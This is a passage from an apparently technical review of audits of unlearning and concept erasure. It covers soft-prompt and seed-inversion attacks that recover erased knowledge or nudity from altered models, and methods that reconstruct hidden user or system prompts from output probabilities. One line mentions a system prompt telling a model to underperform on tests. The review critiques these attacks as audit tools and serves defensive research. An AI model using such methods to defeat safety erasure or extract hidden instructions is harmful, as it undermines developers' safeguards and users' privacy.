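No difference between any two versions of the same model was statistically significant. The measure is coarse, since each search can end only at 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 soft tokens, and the standard deviations were about as large as the averages, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the first row shows that these figures give no information about unlearning, because the search extracts the biographies just as easily from a model that has never seen them. Without that row, a reader would conclude that all seven unlearning methods had failed. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

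In a similar test, the Harry Potter model needed between 4.12 and 6.50 soft tokens on average, depending on the formatting around the question. An unmodified Llama 3 needed 5.61. This comparison is weaker because Llama 3 is a different model and nobody had tried to make it forget the books.

To rule out prior knowledge, Chen and colleagues also used random strings as targets, drawing each character from 94 letters, digits and symbols. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten produced more than 400. Some searches stalled and had to restart from a different point, but no string needed more than ten restarts. The 400-character figure reflects their computing budget and is not an upper limit.

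Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing the attack to prompt tuning, an established way of adapting a model by training a soft prompt on many examples without changing the model's weights. Their search is prompt tuning with a single example, so when the model produces that example, it is only doing what the prompt was trained to make it do.

### How much one vector can hold

A character drawn at random from 94 possibilities carries log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits, so a string of 150 such characters carries about 983 bits. An embedding in Llama 2 consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, about 67 times as much as the string needs. Feng and colleagues estimate that a hard prompt of 100 tokens holds only about 1,500 bits.

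A model can't use all of that room. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can use by optimising one vector for each of many texts and finding the longest text that the model could reproduce with at least 99% of tokens correct. If V is the size of the vocabulary, a vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

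d × b / log₂ V

tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a vocabulary of 128,256, the limit is about 3,860. The measured maximum was 1,568 tokens for passages from books and 792 for random words. Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removed. This came to between 4,500 and 4,900 bits on average, or about 7% of the theoretical room, for natural and random text alike. Smaller models used much less. In Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, one vector removed only about 400 to 500 bits.

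The choice of texts provides another negative control. Some passages came from old books that were probably in the models' training data, and others from fan fiction published after the models' release. The results were nearly the same for both, so familiarity with a text gave no clear advantage.

They also found that a model can reproduce a text perfectly if its uncertainty about the text, before it receives the vector, is below the vector's usable capacity. This helps to explain why Chen and colleagues' counts were so similar. Suppose a forgotten biography contains 20 bits of uncertainty for a model that still retains it and 200 for a model that was never trained on it (both figures are invented). In Llama-3.1-8B, either amount fits easily into one vector, so both models would need only one soft token despite the tenfold difference in uncertainty.

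### Whether held-out questions rescue the method

Chen and colleagues present their result as applying to soft-prompt attacks in general, citing Schwinn and colleagues' work as an example. However, their experiments cover the case where the target contains the answer. A search that aims only for "Certainly, the village is named" can store thousands of bits in the soft prompt, but it has no information about Hogsmeade to store. Testing the soft prompt on questions the search never used provides further protection, because the prompt can't store their answers.

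A soft prompt can still learn what answers tend to look like. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced AutoPrompt's tokens with soft prompts and asked BERT to fill in facts such as a person's birthplace. They fitted one soft prompt to each type of fact, using up to 800 known examples, and tested it on people and things that weren't in those examples. Accuracy rose from 42.2% with AutoPrompt to 48.6% with soft prompts.

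They then repeated the search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned no facts. On a slightly smaller set of facts, the soft prompts still got 19.9% of the held-out answers right, while AutoPrompt got none. Most of the correct answers came from always giving the most common one, such as Antarctica, which was the answer for 72% of the data on continents. A simple classifier that had seen only the example facts also named the correct maker for 62% of products, largely because product names such as BMW M Coupe and Chevrolet Impala include the maker's name.

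Hard prompts may have the same fault, even though AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network. It probably scored zero because that network was too hard for a token search to control. With AutoPrompt's prompts for the trained BERT, Zhong and colleagues found six types of fact for which BERT gave the most common answer more than 95% of the time. *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of factual probing, treats it as an open question whether optimised prompts improve scores by leaking new knowledge into the model.

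To correct for this, Zhong and colleagues excluded every fact that simple statistical models or a retrained blank BERT could predict from the examples. On the remaining 23,493 facts, soft prompts scored 33.0%, compared with 26.7% for AutoPrompt and 24.3% for prompts written by people. Soft prompts therefore seem to recover more real knowledge, although some of the remaining facts may be predictable in ways nobody tested. Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter questions meet this standard fairly well, since no single common answer could be correct for Hogsmeade, Aragog and Fluffy.

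Their experiment on text from the first Harry Potter book is more doubtful. They fitted a soft prompt to 527 pairs of sentences, and it doubled Llama-3-8B's word-overlap score on 100 unseen pairs, from 0.11 to 0.22. They interpret this as extraction of training data, but a soft prompt fitted to hundreds of sentences from one novel could also have picked up the novel's style and character names.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes close to a negative control for a universal attack on hazardous knowledge, because it tested models whose developers had filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. The attack fitted one perturbation of the models' internal values, applied at several layers, to 32 questions that were not in the test. The filtered models resisted it about as well as models with defences designed to block such attacks. They could still use hazardous information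 when a prompt supplied it, so they would presumably have used answers injected by the attack too. Their resistance suggests that fitting one perturbation to a few dozen questions adds little information that helps answer others.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, goes further and fits a soft prompt to a whole task. The measure is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the average loss below a chosen threshold T:

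C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

M is the model, D is the set of examples and n is the number of soft tokens. A small C means the behaviour is easy to reach. C resembles Chen and colleagues' count, but each soft prompt has to work for a huge number of examples and Nordby calculates the loss on unseen data, so the prompt has little room to store individual answers. In one test, Nordby tried to use soft prompts to improve how well small models predict text from their own training data. Even 64 soft tokens made no difference, although a single one can make a model recite a random string.

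A soft prompt can lower a model's loss on a task without giving it much of the underlying skill. With 512 soft tokens, a 70-million-parameter model's loss on unseen chess games fell from 2.99 to 0.99, yet even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the soft prompt mainly taught the format in which players record their moves. Nordby also argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its workings from a soft prompt, because the same kind of optimisation built it. This is too strong in practice, because many of Nordby's searches ended before converging and some became unstable, so a search could easily fail to find an ability the model has.

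### Hard prompts and newer audits

Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts might suit audits better because they are weaker. They have doubts about this too, because GCG takes so much compute that people often use it to force only the beginning of an answer, and it is unclear whether a model would then continue with the specific passage it was supposed to forget. They leave the question to future work.

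It remains unsettled how much of the correct answer the search target should include. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tests unlearned models with a 20-token suffix optimised towards the first eight tokens of the correct answer, and likens this to forcing an agreeable opening. But unlike an agreeable opening, eight tokens can contain the whole answer, such as "The capital of Norland is Vell Harbour", so the search may be aiming at the fact it is supposed to recover.

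*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that accept images as well as text. One of its attacks learns a single change to an image from some of the items the model was meant to forget, then tests that change on others. Because pixels vary almost as smoothly as embeddings, a continuous search over them can find an image that ordinary users could upload.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) recovered unlearned information without optimising a prompt. They trained models on the invented personal details of 400 people and then applied five unlearning methods. Their auditor sees the question and the beginning of the answer, up to the missing detail. Several of the methods make the correct answer less likely, so the auditor chooses the *least* likely letter or digit at each position. Against one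 of these methods, the auditor recovered unlearned postcodes with a character-matching score of about 97%. The postcode format allows 17.6 million possibilities, too many for lucky guesses to explain the result.

As a negative control, Hu and colleagues ran the same procedure on a model trained without the forgotten details, and its postcode score did not change. The test covered only five people's postcodes, and the auditor had to know how the unlearning worked. Choosing the least likely characters makes no sense when the unlearning method only trains the model to refuse, so for that method the auditor chose the most likely valid characters, which cut the error on postcodes from 47% to 13%. The same approach recovered little after negative preference optimisation, a gentler way of making the forgotten answers less likely.

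*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much forgotten knowledge remains in a model's internal values, again without searching for a prompt. Its estimates correlated moderately (0.45 to 0.71) with the success of two attacks that modify the model. One of those attacks retrains the model, which can add knowledge, so correlation with its success is imperfect evidence that the estimates are right.

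## Inverting image generators to find erased concepts

An auditor can check an image generator by taking a picture of an erased concept and searching for the seed latent, or starting noise, that makes the altered model generate it. Researchers have tried this mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model.

### From noise to picture and back

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the picture. An encoder turns the picture into an image latent, an array of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns such an array back into a picture. The part that generates is a denoising network. During training, the developers mix an image latent z₀ with random noise ε:

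z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t sets how much of the image is left at step t. It falls from 1 at step 0 to almost 0 at the last step, T. The network receives z_t, the step number and a caption, and learns to predict the noise.

To make a new picture, the computer draws a seed latent z_T at random and removes the noise over about 50 steps. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a common sampling method, adds no randomness after the start, so the same seed and prompt always give the same picture. At each step, the network predicts the noise in z_t, and the computer subtracts it to estimate the clean image latent. The computer then mixes the predicted noise back into the estimate, in the smaller proportion used at step t − 1.

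DDIM inversion goes the other way. It starts from the encoded target picture and works up to a seed latent. Rearranging the generation step gives

z_t = C₁ · z_{t−1} + C₂ · ε_θ(z_t)

where ε_θ(z_t) is the network's noise prediction and C₁ and C₂ depend only on ᾱ. The unknown z_t appears on both sides, because the network can't predict the noise in a latent that nobody has calculated yet. Standard DDIM inversion substitutes the prediction for z_{t−1}, on the assumption that neighbouring latents lead to nearly the same prediction.

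A latent with a single number shows how the error grows. If C₁ = 0.75, C₂ = 0.35, and the network always predicts noise equal to half its input, then for z_{t−1} = 1 the exact equation is z_t = 0.75 + 0.175 · z_t, which gives z_t ≈ 0.909. The approximation uses the prediction for z_{t−1}, which is 0.5, and gives 0.925. Generating from 0.925 leads back to 1.0175 instead of 1. If the same error occurred at each of 50 steps, the regenerated number would be about 2.4 times too large. Real steps are smaller and have smaller errors, but the errors still add up.

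### Learning a new word for the concept

The auditor can also leave the seed random and search for a new word. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, called this concept inversion. They took a few pictures of the erased concept from Google Images (six for a style, 25 for a person, 30 for an object) and optimised one embedding vector v, much like a soft prompt of a single token. The search minimises the average of

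‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, v)‖²

over the example pictures. The computer adds known noise to a picture, runs the erased network with v in the prompt, and adjusts v so that the network predicts the noise better. The network's weights stay the same.

Pham and colleagues tested the search for embeddings that recover erased concepts on seven erasure methods and ten kinds of object, generating 500 pictures each time. When the prompt named the erased object, an image classifier recognised it in 9.9% of pictures on average. With the learned embedding, this rose to 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the unaltered model. The share of recognisable pictures of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie rose from 8.2% to 67.1%. A few searches failed. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, for example, the model never produced a recognisable church or springer spaniel with either kind of prompt. Pham and colleagues note that models on which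 the search failed could also produce poor pictures for unrelated prompts.

Each embedding had to work from hundreds of random seeds, so it could not simply store the layout of one picture, but it could still have taught the model something new. Pham and colleagues adapted their search from textual inversion, a technique designed to add information to a generator, such as the appearance of a user's own object, from a few photographs. For nudity, the embedding seems to have done more than recover what was erased, because a detector counted 171 exposed body parts with the learned embedding, compared with about 100 in 4,703 pictures from the unaltered model and 26 on average after erasure.

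Pham and colleagues therefore ran two negative controls. In the first, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros, and textual inversion produced worse zeros with that model. In the second, they searched Stable Diffusion for four film characters. The search worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear many times in the training images, than for Gwen Stacy, who is rare there, or Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out too late to be included. These controls test the right case, a working generator that lacks one concept, but they compare example pictures rather than scores, so they don't show how much of the 57.9% is due to injection.

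### Prompts, embeddings and seeds compared

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of inversion on the same models. They erased ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, with three methods. ESD retrains the model to steer away from the concept. UCE uses a formula to edit the layers where text enters the network. Receler also trains against adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the erased concept.

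| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial text prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Seed inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Seed inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

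Receler's extra training helped against text and, to some extent, against learned embeddings, but not against seeds inverted on the erased model. For UCE, a seed found on the original model worked as well as one found on the erased model, probably because UCE changes only how the network responds to text and so has little effect when the prompt is empty.

The last row is difficult to interpret because it barely varies. Three different methods may all have left the concept intact, or DDIM inversion may reproduce almost any picture regardless of what the model has learned. Weng and colleagues write that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information".

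They also propose a defence that finds the region of the partly denoised latent corresponding to the concept and overwrites it with fresh noise. This cut the rates in the last row to 35.1%, 54.4% and 42.2%. We would expect this drop if the latent had been carrying the object, but an unaltered model with an empty prompt would also have no particular reason to redraw an airplane in the overwritten region.

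### Asking whether the seed is likely

A seed that reproduces a picture may be too unlikely for a user ever to draw by chance. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) therefore measured both the picture's quality and the seed's likelihood. They define a concept as forgotten if no likely seed leads to a good picture of it. They tested nine erasure methods on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish). They inverted the pictures with Renoise, which refines the noise prediction several times at each step to reduce the DDIM error, and gave the model each picture's caption as a prompt.

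For a seed z containing k numbers, the negative log-likelihood under the normal distribution from which users draw seeds is

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log 2π + ½‖z‖²

With 16,384 numbers, random seeds average about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. A lower value is not always better. A seed made entirely of zeros has the lowest value possible, about 15,000, but the model never met such a seed in training and draws a poor picture from it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how far a set of seeds lies from ordinary random seeds:

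d(E, R) = EMD(NLL(E), NLL(N)) / EMD(NLL(R), NLL(N))

E is the set of seeds for pictures of the erased concept, R is the set of seeds for unrelated photographs, and N is random noise. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into another. A value of 1 means that the erased pictures' seeds are as ordinary as those of other photographs. Successful erasure should make the value much higher, and Rusanovsky and colleagues use 43 to illustrate a clear separation.

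When the researchers looked for one seed per picture, the largest value was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes (an appendix gives 2.43). They conclude that the concepts were still recoverable after all nine methods. The appendix also gives results for the original model for comparison. Picture quality here is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a pixel-by-pixel measure of similarity in decibels (dB).

| Concept | Distance, erased models | Distance, original model | Quality, erased models | Quality, original model |
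|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 | 34.1–34.3 | 34.2 |
| Van Gogh | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 | 27.3–27.6 | 27.6 |
| Church | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 | 28.7–28.8 | 28.7 |
| Garbage truck | 1.05–1.98 | 1.98 | 28.9–29.0 | 29.0 |
| Parachute | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 | 32.3–32.5 | 32.5 |
| Tench | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

The distance for parachutes was already 2.17 before ESD erased them, so ESD added very little to it. Picture quality also barely changed. These results fit the conclusion that the concepts survived, but they also resemble the soft-prompt results on TOFU, where the search needed about as many vectors for models that had never seen the biographies. A model that had never learned about parachutes might also have scored 32 dB.

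The ratio can also hide large changes. For nudity, the method EraseDiff has a distance of only 0.54, which looks like no erasure, even though the seeds for nude pictures lay more than five times as far from random noise as in the original model. The ratio fell because the seeds for unrelated photographs lay almost 14 times as far from the noise.

A more basic weakness of the likelihood measure is that the NLL depends only on ‖z‖², the sum of the seed's squared numbers, and not on how those numbers are arranged. If someone rescaled a photograph's latent until that sum was 16,384, a typical total for a seed, it would count as an ordinary seed even though the photograph was still plainly in it.

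### Many seeds for one picture

Rusanovsky and colleagues found ten different seeds for the same picture. For each seed, they started from the latent of a different unrelated photograph, adjusted it over 3,000 steps until the decoder turned it into the target picture, then inverted the result to a seed. A developer who retrains a model to draw something else from one seed for a forbidden picture might therefore leave other seeds that still produce it.

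The seeds differed considerably. The average cosine distance between them was 0.6 to 0.8 for most models and concepts, where 0 means the arrays point the same way and about 1 is typical of unrelated noise. In one case, the seeds lay about 152 units from the seed found by ordinary inversion, with a standard deviation under 3, compared with about 181 units between two unrelated random seeds. Blocking one seed would therefore leave many others. The pictures were somewhat worse, at about 23 dB for churches and Van Gogh, and the seeds were sometimes less ordinary. The relative distance reached 6.57 for ESD on Van Gogh, though it was already 4.89 in the original model.

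They also tried a picture that the model could not have learned, made by cutting a picture of a church into small patches and shuffling them. They inverted the scrambled picture on a model that had lost the concept of churches, regenerated it and put the patches back in order. A classifier's confidence that the result showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. But the picture's similarity to the word "church" fell only 10% as measured by CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text.

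Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may look too powerful for the task, but point out that their measures did distinguish the scrambled picture of a church from the original. The scrambled picture was reconstructed at 15 dB, and its seed had an NLL of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average for random noise. The original's seed had an NLL of 23,050, about two standard deviations below it. This is only partly reassuring, because a scrambled church is much stranger than an intact picture of something the model has never seen, and so is easier to detect.

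### Correcting the path with TINA+

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, invert pictures with an empty prompt, so that changes to the model's handling of text have as little effect as possible. If the prompt names the erased concept, the altered model works against the inversion. The drawback of an empty prompt is that the DDIM approximation becomes less accurate without text to guide the predictions. Their first method, TINA, deals with this by searching at each step for a z_t that satisfies the exact equation. It minimises the fixed-point loss

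L_fp = ‖C₁ · z_{t−1} + C₂ · ε_θ(z_t) − z_t‖²

In the one-number example, the search starts from the usual estimate, 0.925. Putting this into the right-hand side of the exact equation gives 0.912, so the loss is about 0.00017. At 0.909, the two sides agree and the loss is zero. For a real latent, the search makes 25 gradient updates at each step.

More accurate inversion created a new problem, because TINA could also reproduce pictures with a network that had never been trained. TINA+ tries to rule out such cases by checking the latent's energy, S_t = ‖z_t‖², which is the same quantity that determines likelihood in Rusanovsky and colleagues' test. Adding noise to an image latent in the normal way would give an average energy of

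m_t = ᾱ_t · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

where D is 16,384, the number of entries. The variance of the energy, v_t, also has an exact formula. TINA+ calculates how many standard deviations the actual energy lies from the average, r_t = (S_t − m_t)/√v_t, and adds the penalty

L_eng = max(0, −r_t − 10)²

The penalty is zero unless the energy is more than ten standard deviations below average. At the last step, the average is close to 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 181, so the penalty begins when the energy is roughly 11% below average. TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion, where tiny errors have large effects, and instead adds the right amount of random noise directly to the image latent.

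Xiang and colleagues tested eight methods of erasing nudity. TINA+ restored it in 91.7% of cases on average, compared with 57.5% for UnlearnDiffAtk, the best of five attacks that search for text prompts. The gap was widest for models trained to withstand such attacks. Against STEREO, one of the strongest defences, TINA+ succeeded in 97.5% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 25.4%. For Van Gogh's style, the averages were 66.8% and 46.9%. TINA+ also had the higher average for each of the four objects tested, although UnlearnDiffAtk did better against some weaker defences. On PixArt, a generator with a different architecture, TINA+ restored an erased parachute in 42 of 50 cases.

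The two attacks used the same target pictures for nudity, but TINA+ can pass more information about each target to the model. UnlearnDiffAtk works only through a text prompt, whereas TINA+ produces a seed with as many numbers as the target picture's latent. Xiang and colleagues had also generated the target pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 before the erasure, so the original model could certainly produce every target.

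### The control with an untrained network

To measure false positives, Xiang and colleagues replaced the denoising network with one whose weights were random. It had learned nothing about any concept, so every recognisable result was a false positive. They used 50 target pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, with these results:

| Method | Van Gogh "recovered" | Taylor Swift "recovered" |
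|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, skipping the first tenth | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

Plain DDIM inversion, the method behind the 93–95% rates in M-ErasureBench, therefore "finds" Taylor Swift 86% of the time in a network that contains no knowledge of her. The two experiments used different pictures and detectors, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. But without a control, the M-ErasureBench result is very weak evidence that the models retained the erased concepts. TINA's greater accuracy made the false positives more common.

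An untrained network can return a picture, for example, if it predicts no noise. The inversion equation then becomes z_t = C₁ · z_{t−1}, which only shrinks the latent at each step. The final "seed" is a faint copy of the picture's latent. Generation enlarges it by the same factors, and the decoder, which still works, turns it back into the picture of Taylor Swift. A faint copy has very little energy, and Xiang and colleagues observed the energy collapsing when they inverted pictures on the untrained network. The penalty prevents the network from returning a picture this way.

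The zeros in the last row are a real improvement, but they are less reassuring than they look because the penalty was likely to succeed on this test. Xiang and colleagues designed it after studying how the energy behaved on an untrained network. They made it one-sided because the energy there was too low, and then tested the penalty on the same kind of network.

An untrained network is also a poor substitute for a model that has lost a concept. It can't remove noise from any picture, so once the penalty blocks the shortcut, it should fail on every subject. An erased model can still generate images well. It has learned about faces, hair, stage lighting and thousands of other people, and might assemble a good likeness of Taylor Swift from a detailed enough seed even if it had never been trained on pictures of her. The control shows that TINA+ can distinguish a trained generator from an untrained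 one, but not whether it can identify a trained generator that lacks one particular concept, which is what auditors need to know.

Finding a seed that reproduces a picture proves little about whether the model retains an erased concept, because such a seed can exist for any picture, including one of something the model never encountered. The seed latent and the image latent both contain 16,384 numbers, and DDIM adds no randomness between them. If the steps are small and the inversion is exact, each image latent leads to one seed, and that seed leads back to the same latent. Stored at 16 bits per number, a seed can hold about 262,000 bits, four times as much as one of Llama 2's embedding vectors. The auditor also has the finished picture before the search begins, unlike someone trying to reconstruct a training photograph from a classifier. The evidence therefore has to come from how typical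 the seed is of random noise, and TINA+ checks only whether the seed's total energy is much too low.

Xiang and colleagues also fed seeds for four erased objects into the altered models and plotted the networks' internal values. These values grouped by object, although the seeds did not. The researchers take this as a sign that knowledge of the concepts remains. However, the seeds were turning into pictures of fish, churches, parachutes and trucks, which look very different, so a network that had never learned these categories might separate them too.

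A better control would be a full-sized generator trained on everything except the concept, like Pham and colleagues' digit model trained without zeros, but training one would be expensive. A cheaper control would be to run TINA+ on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pictures of Spider-Man 2099, who is missing from its training data. If TINA+ recovered him as readily as Taylor Swift, the method could not show that a model has retained her likeness.

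The results of the two kinds of inversion differ most on STEREO. Xiang and colleagues ran Pham and colleagues' embedding search on STEREO models, and it recovered Van Gogh's style in 4% of cases, nudity in 17% and tench in 2%. TINA+ recovered them in 46%, 97% and 66%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that STEREO blocks access through text but leaves the visual knowledge in place. But the results would be the same if STEREO had removed much of that knowledge and the seeds had put it back.

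### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model still has the concept, but a prompt that names it now guides the model towards something else. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model towards the concept, but the model has become unlikely to draw it and produces something similar. No single test can reliably tell the two apart, so Lu and colleagues ran several on seven erasure methods, using ten objects and three artists' styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept, in per cent.

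| Method | Prompt names the concept | Learned embedding | Original model draws first 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise at each step | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
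| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when tested with an ordinary prompt, but they differ sharply when tested with the learned embedding. UCE and the two forms of ESD behave as if they only avoid the concept, while gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at drawing it, comes closest to destroying it. The last column shows that the methods that best resist the embedding also do the most damage to concepts nobody wanted to erase.

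Gradient ascent's 0.6% shows that the embedding search does not succeed on every trained generator. It is an imperfect negative control, because the model also draws unrelated objects very badly, and that alone may explain the failure. Still, the embedding search separates the methods far better than the inverted seeds did in M-ErasureBench.

The other tests need more caution. When the original model runs the first ten steps, it may already have outlined a church for the erased model to finish. Lu and colleagues also masked part of a picture and had the erased model fill the gap. The classifier still recognised between 62% and 69% of the results, but it classified the whole picture, including the area outside the mask.

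Adding extra noise at each step gives the model no picture to copy. But Lu and colleagues made several attempts and kept the one that best matched the concept's name, which raises the score. Much of the effect may also come from ordinary randomness, since extra noise gave 21.9% for UCE, while standard samplers that add a normal amount of noise gave 17% to 18%. In a few cases, extra noise brought back a church when both the embedding search and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed, so a concept may remain even if the strongest search fails to find it.

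### Internal features and ordinary seeds

Some newer tests change the network's internal values instead of the seed or prompt. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites those values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene, and selected features that responded to the concept in the original model but only weakly after erasure. They then added the original model's values for a few dozen of these features while the erased model was generating images. They used the same addition for every test prompt and seed, and the test scenes were new.

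As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features. With ESD-x, cats returned in 74% of pictures, compared with none for the random features. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% for the random features. Monet's style did not return with any of the six methods, and Pikachu returned in at most 25% of pictures. These scores are somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and reported whichever did better on the test. Some pictures the detector accepted contained only textures or parts of the object.

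The random features rule out that any disturbance of the network would bring the concept back. They don't rule out that the added values themselves inject the concept, because those values come from a model that can still generate it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the erased model responds to the direction they supply. But a single fixed addition that works across new scenes and seeds can't contain a finished picture, whereas an inverted seed can.

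The simplest test uses ordinary prompts and random seeds, with no search. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models with erased concepts in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, and nearly 1,000 of 4,000 pictures still contained the erased concept. Benchmarks often use one fixed seed for each prompt, but a prompt that looks safe with one seed may not be safe with another. Among prompts that had passed with a single seed, the concept returned in up to 55% of pictures when the seed changed.

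No optimised seed or embedding could have supplied the concept here, so unless the detector made a mistake, these pictures show what the model can still draw. The method is weaker at finding rare failures. If a concept returns for one seed in 20, an auditor needs 59 random seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor would almost certainly miss a concept that returns for only one seed in a billion.

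Komaei Koma and colleagues blame the way developers carry out erasure. Most methods train on random seeds, but only some of those seeds still produce the concept, which means much of the training uses images that were already harmless. Their method gives more weight to seeds whose images still contain the concept, according to a classifier. For nudity, this reduced the rate at which the concept returned on new seeds by an average of 67% across four erasure methods.

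## Recovering the original prompt or the training data

The searches described so far succeed if they find any input that produces the target output. Some researchers attempt the harder task of recovering the input someone actually used, such as a customer's private prompt, or the model's training data. The methods overlap, but these researchers are trying to learn what the model was given, not whether some input can produce a particular output.

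### A working prompt or the original prompt

*PTP* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct prompts from a language model's outputs. It sets the easier goal of finding any member of the preimage, the set of all prompts that lead to the target output or something close enough. In the toy model from the first section, the preimage of "Vell Harbour" contains "Norland capital" and probably a prompt telling the model to repeat "Vell Harbour".

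The original prompt matters when an auditor investigates something a model has already done. Suppose the auditor finds a dangerous answer without the prompt that led to it. If the user pasted the dangerous material into the prompt and asked for a summary, the auditor learns little from the answer about what the model knew. The knowledge probably came from the model if the user asked a one-line question. The auditor can't tell which of these happened from a substitute prompt found by search.

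*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes recovering a user's prompt from recovering a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before the user's text. Someone trying to recover a user's prompt usually has only one output, but a system prompt can be recovered by asking the model many questions and collecting the outputs. The system prompt could matter a great deal in an audit because it might contain an instruction to perform badly on certain tests.

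### Reading the prompt from next-token probabilities

A model's written answer carries much less information about the prompt than the next-token probabilities used to generate it. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, showed this by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 passages from Wikipedia. A swap far from the end of the text had little effect on the most likely next tokens, but it detectably changed the probabilities of unlikely ones.

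They then trained a second model, an inverter, to write out the prompt from these probabilities. They used T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters that turns one sequence into another. Llama 2 gives each of 32,000 tokens a probability of coming next. Morris and colleagues split these 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces and fed them to T5 in place of words. They trained the inverter on about 2.3 million instructions and tested it on others they had held out. It recovered 26.6% of the prompts exactly for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23.4% for the chat version. An inverter given only the chat model's text recovered none exactly.

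Online services often hide the probabilities but let customers add a bias to a token's score. Morris and colleagues showed that this is enough to work out the hidden probabilities. After "Norland map", the toy model gives "of" a probability of 0.50 and "Vell" 0.10. Someone who can see only the top token can raise the bias on "Vell" until it overtakes "of" at log 5, or about 1.61. "Vell" must therefore be one-fifth as likely as "of". Repeating this for every token gives the whole list of probabilities.

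Some of the inverter's mistakes looked plausible. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck, having published *Of Mice and Men* in 1937, won the Nobel Prize that year. The inverter's version asked whether *The Catcher in the Rye*, published by J.D. Salinger in 1951, won the Pulitzer Prize that year. Salinger's novel did come out in 1951, but the prompt never mentioned it. Llama's probabilities did not favour either title, and Morris and colleagues point out that T5 had learned a lot from Wikipedia. The inverter supplied the fact itself, so a fluent, accurate-looking reconstruction is poor evidence that the prompt contained those details.

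Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found a way to use the probabilities from many output tokens instead of one. Their method, PILS, relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. The model has by then reduced the text to a hidden state h, a list of D numbers. Each token i has its own list of weights, wᵢ, and its log-probability is

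log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The second term is the same for every token, so it disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h

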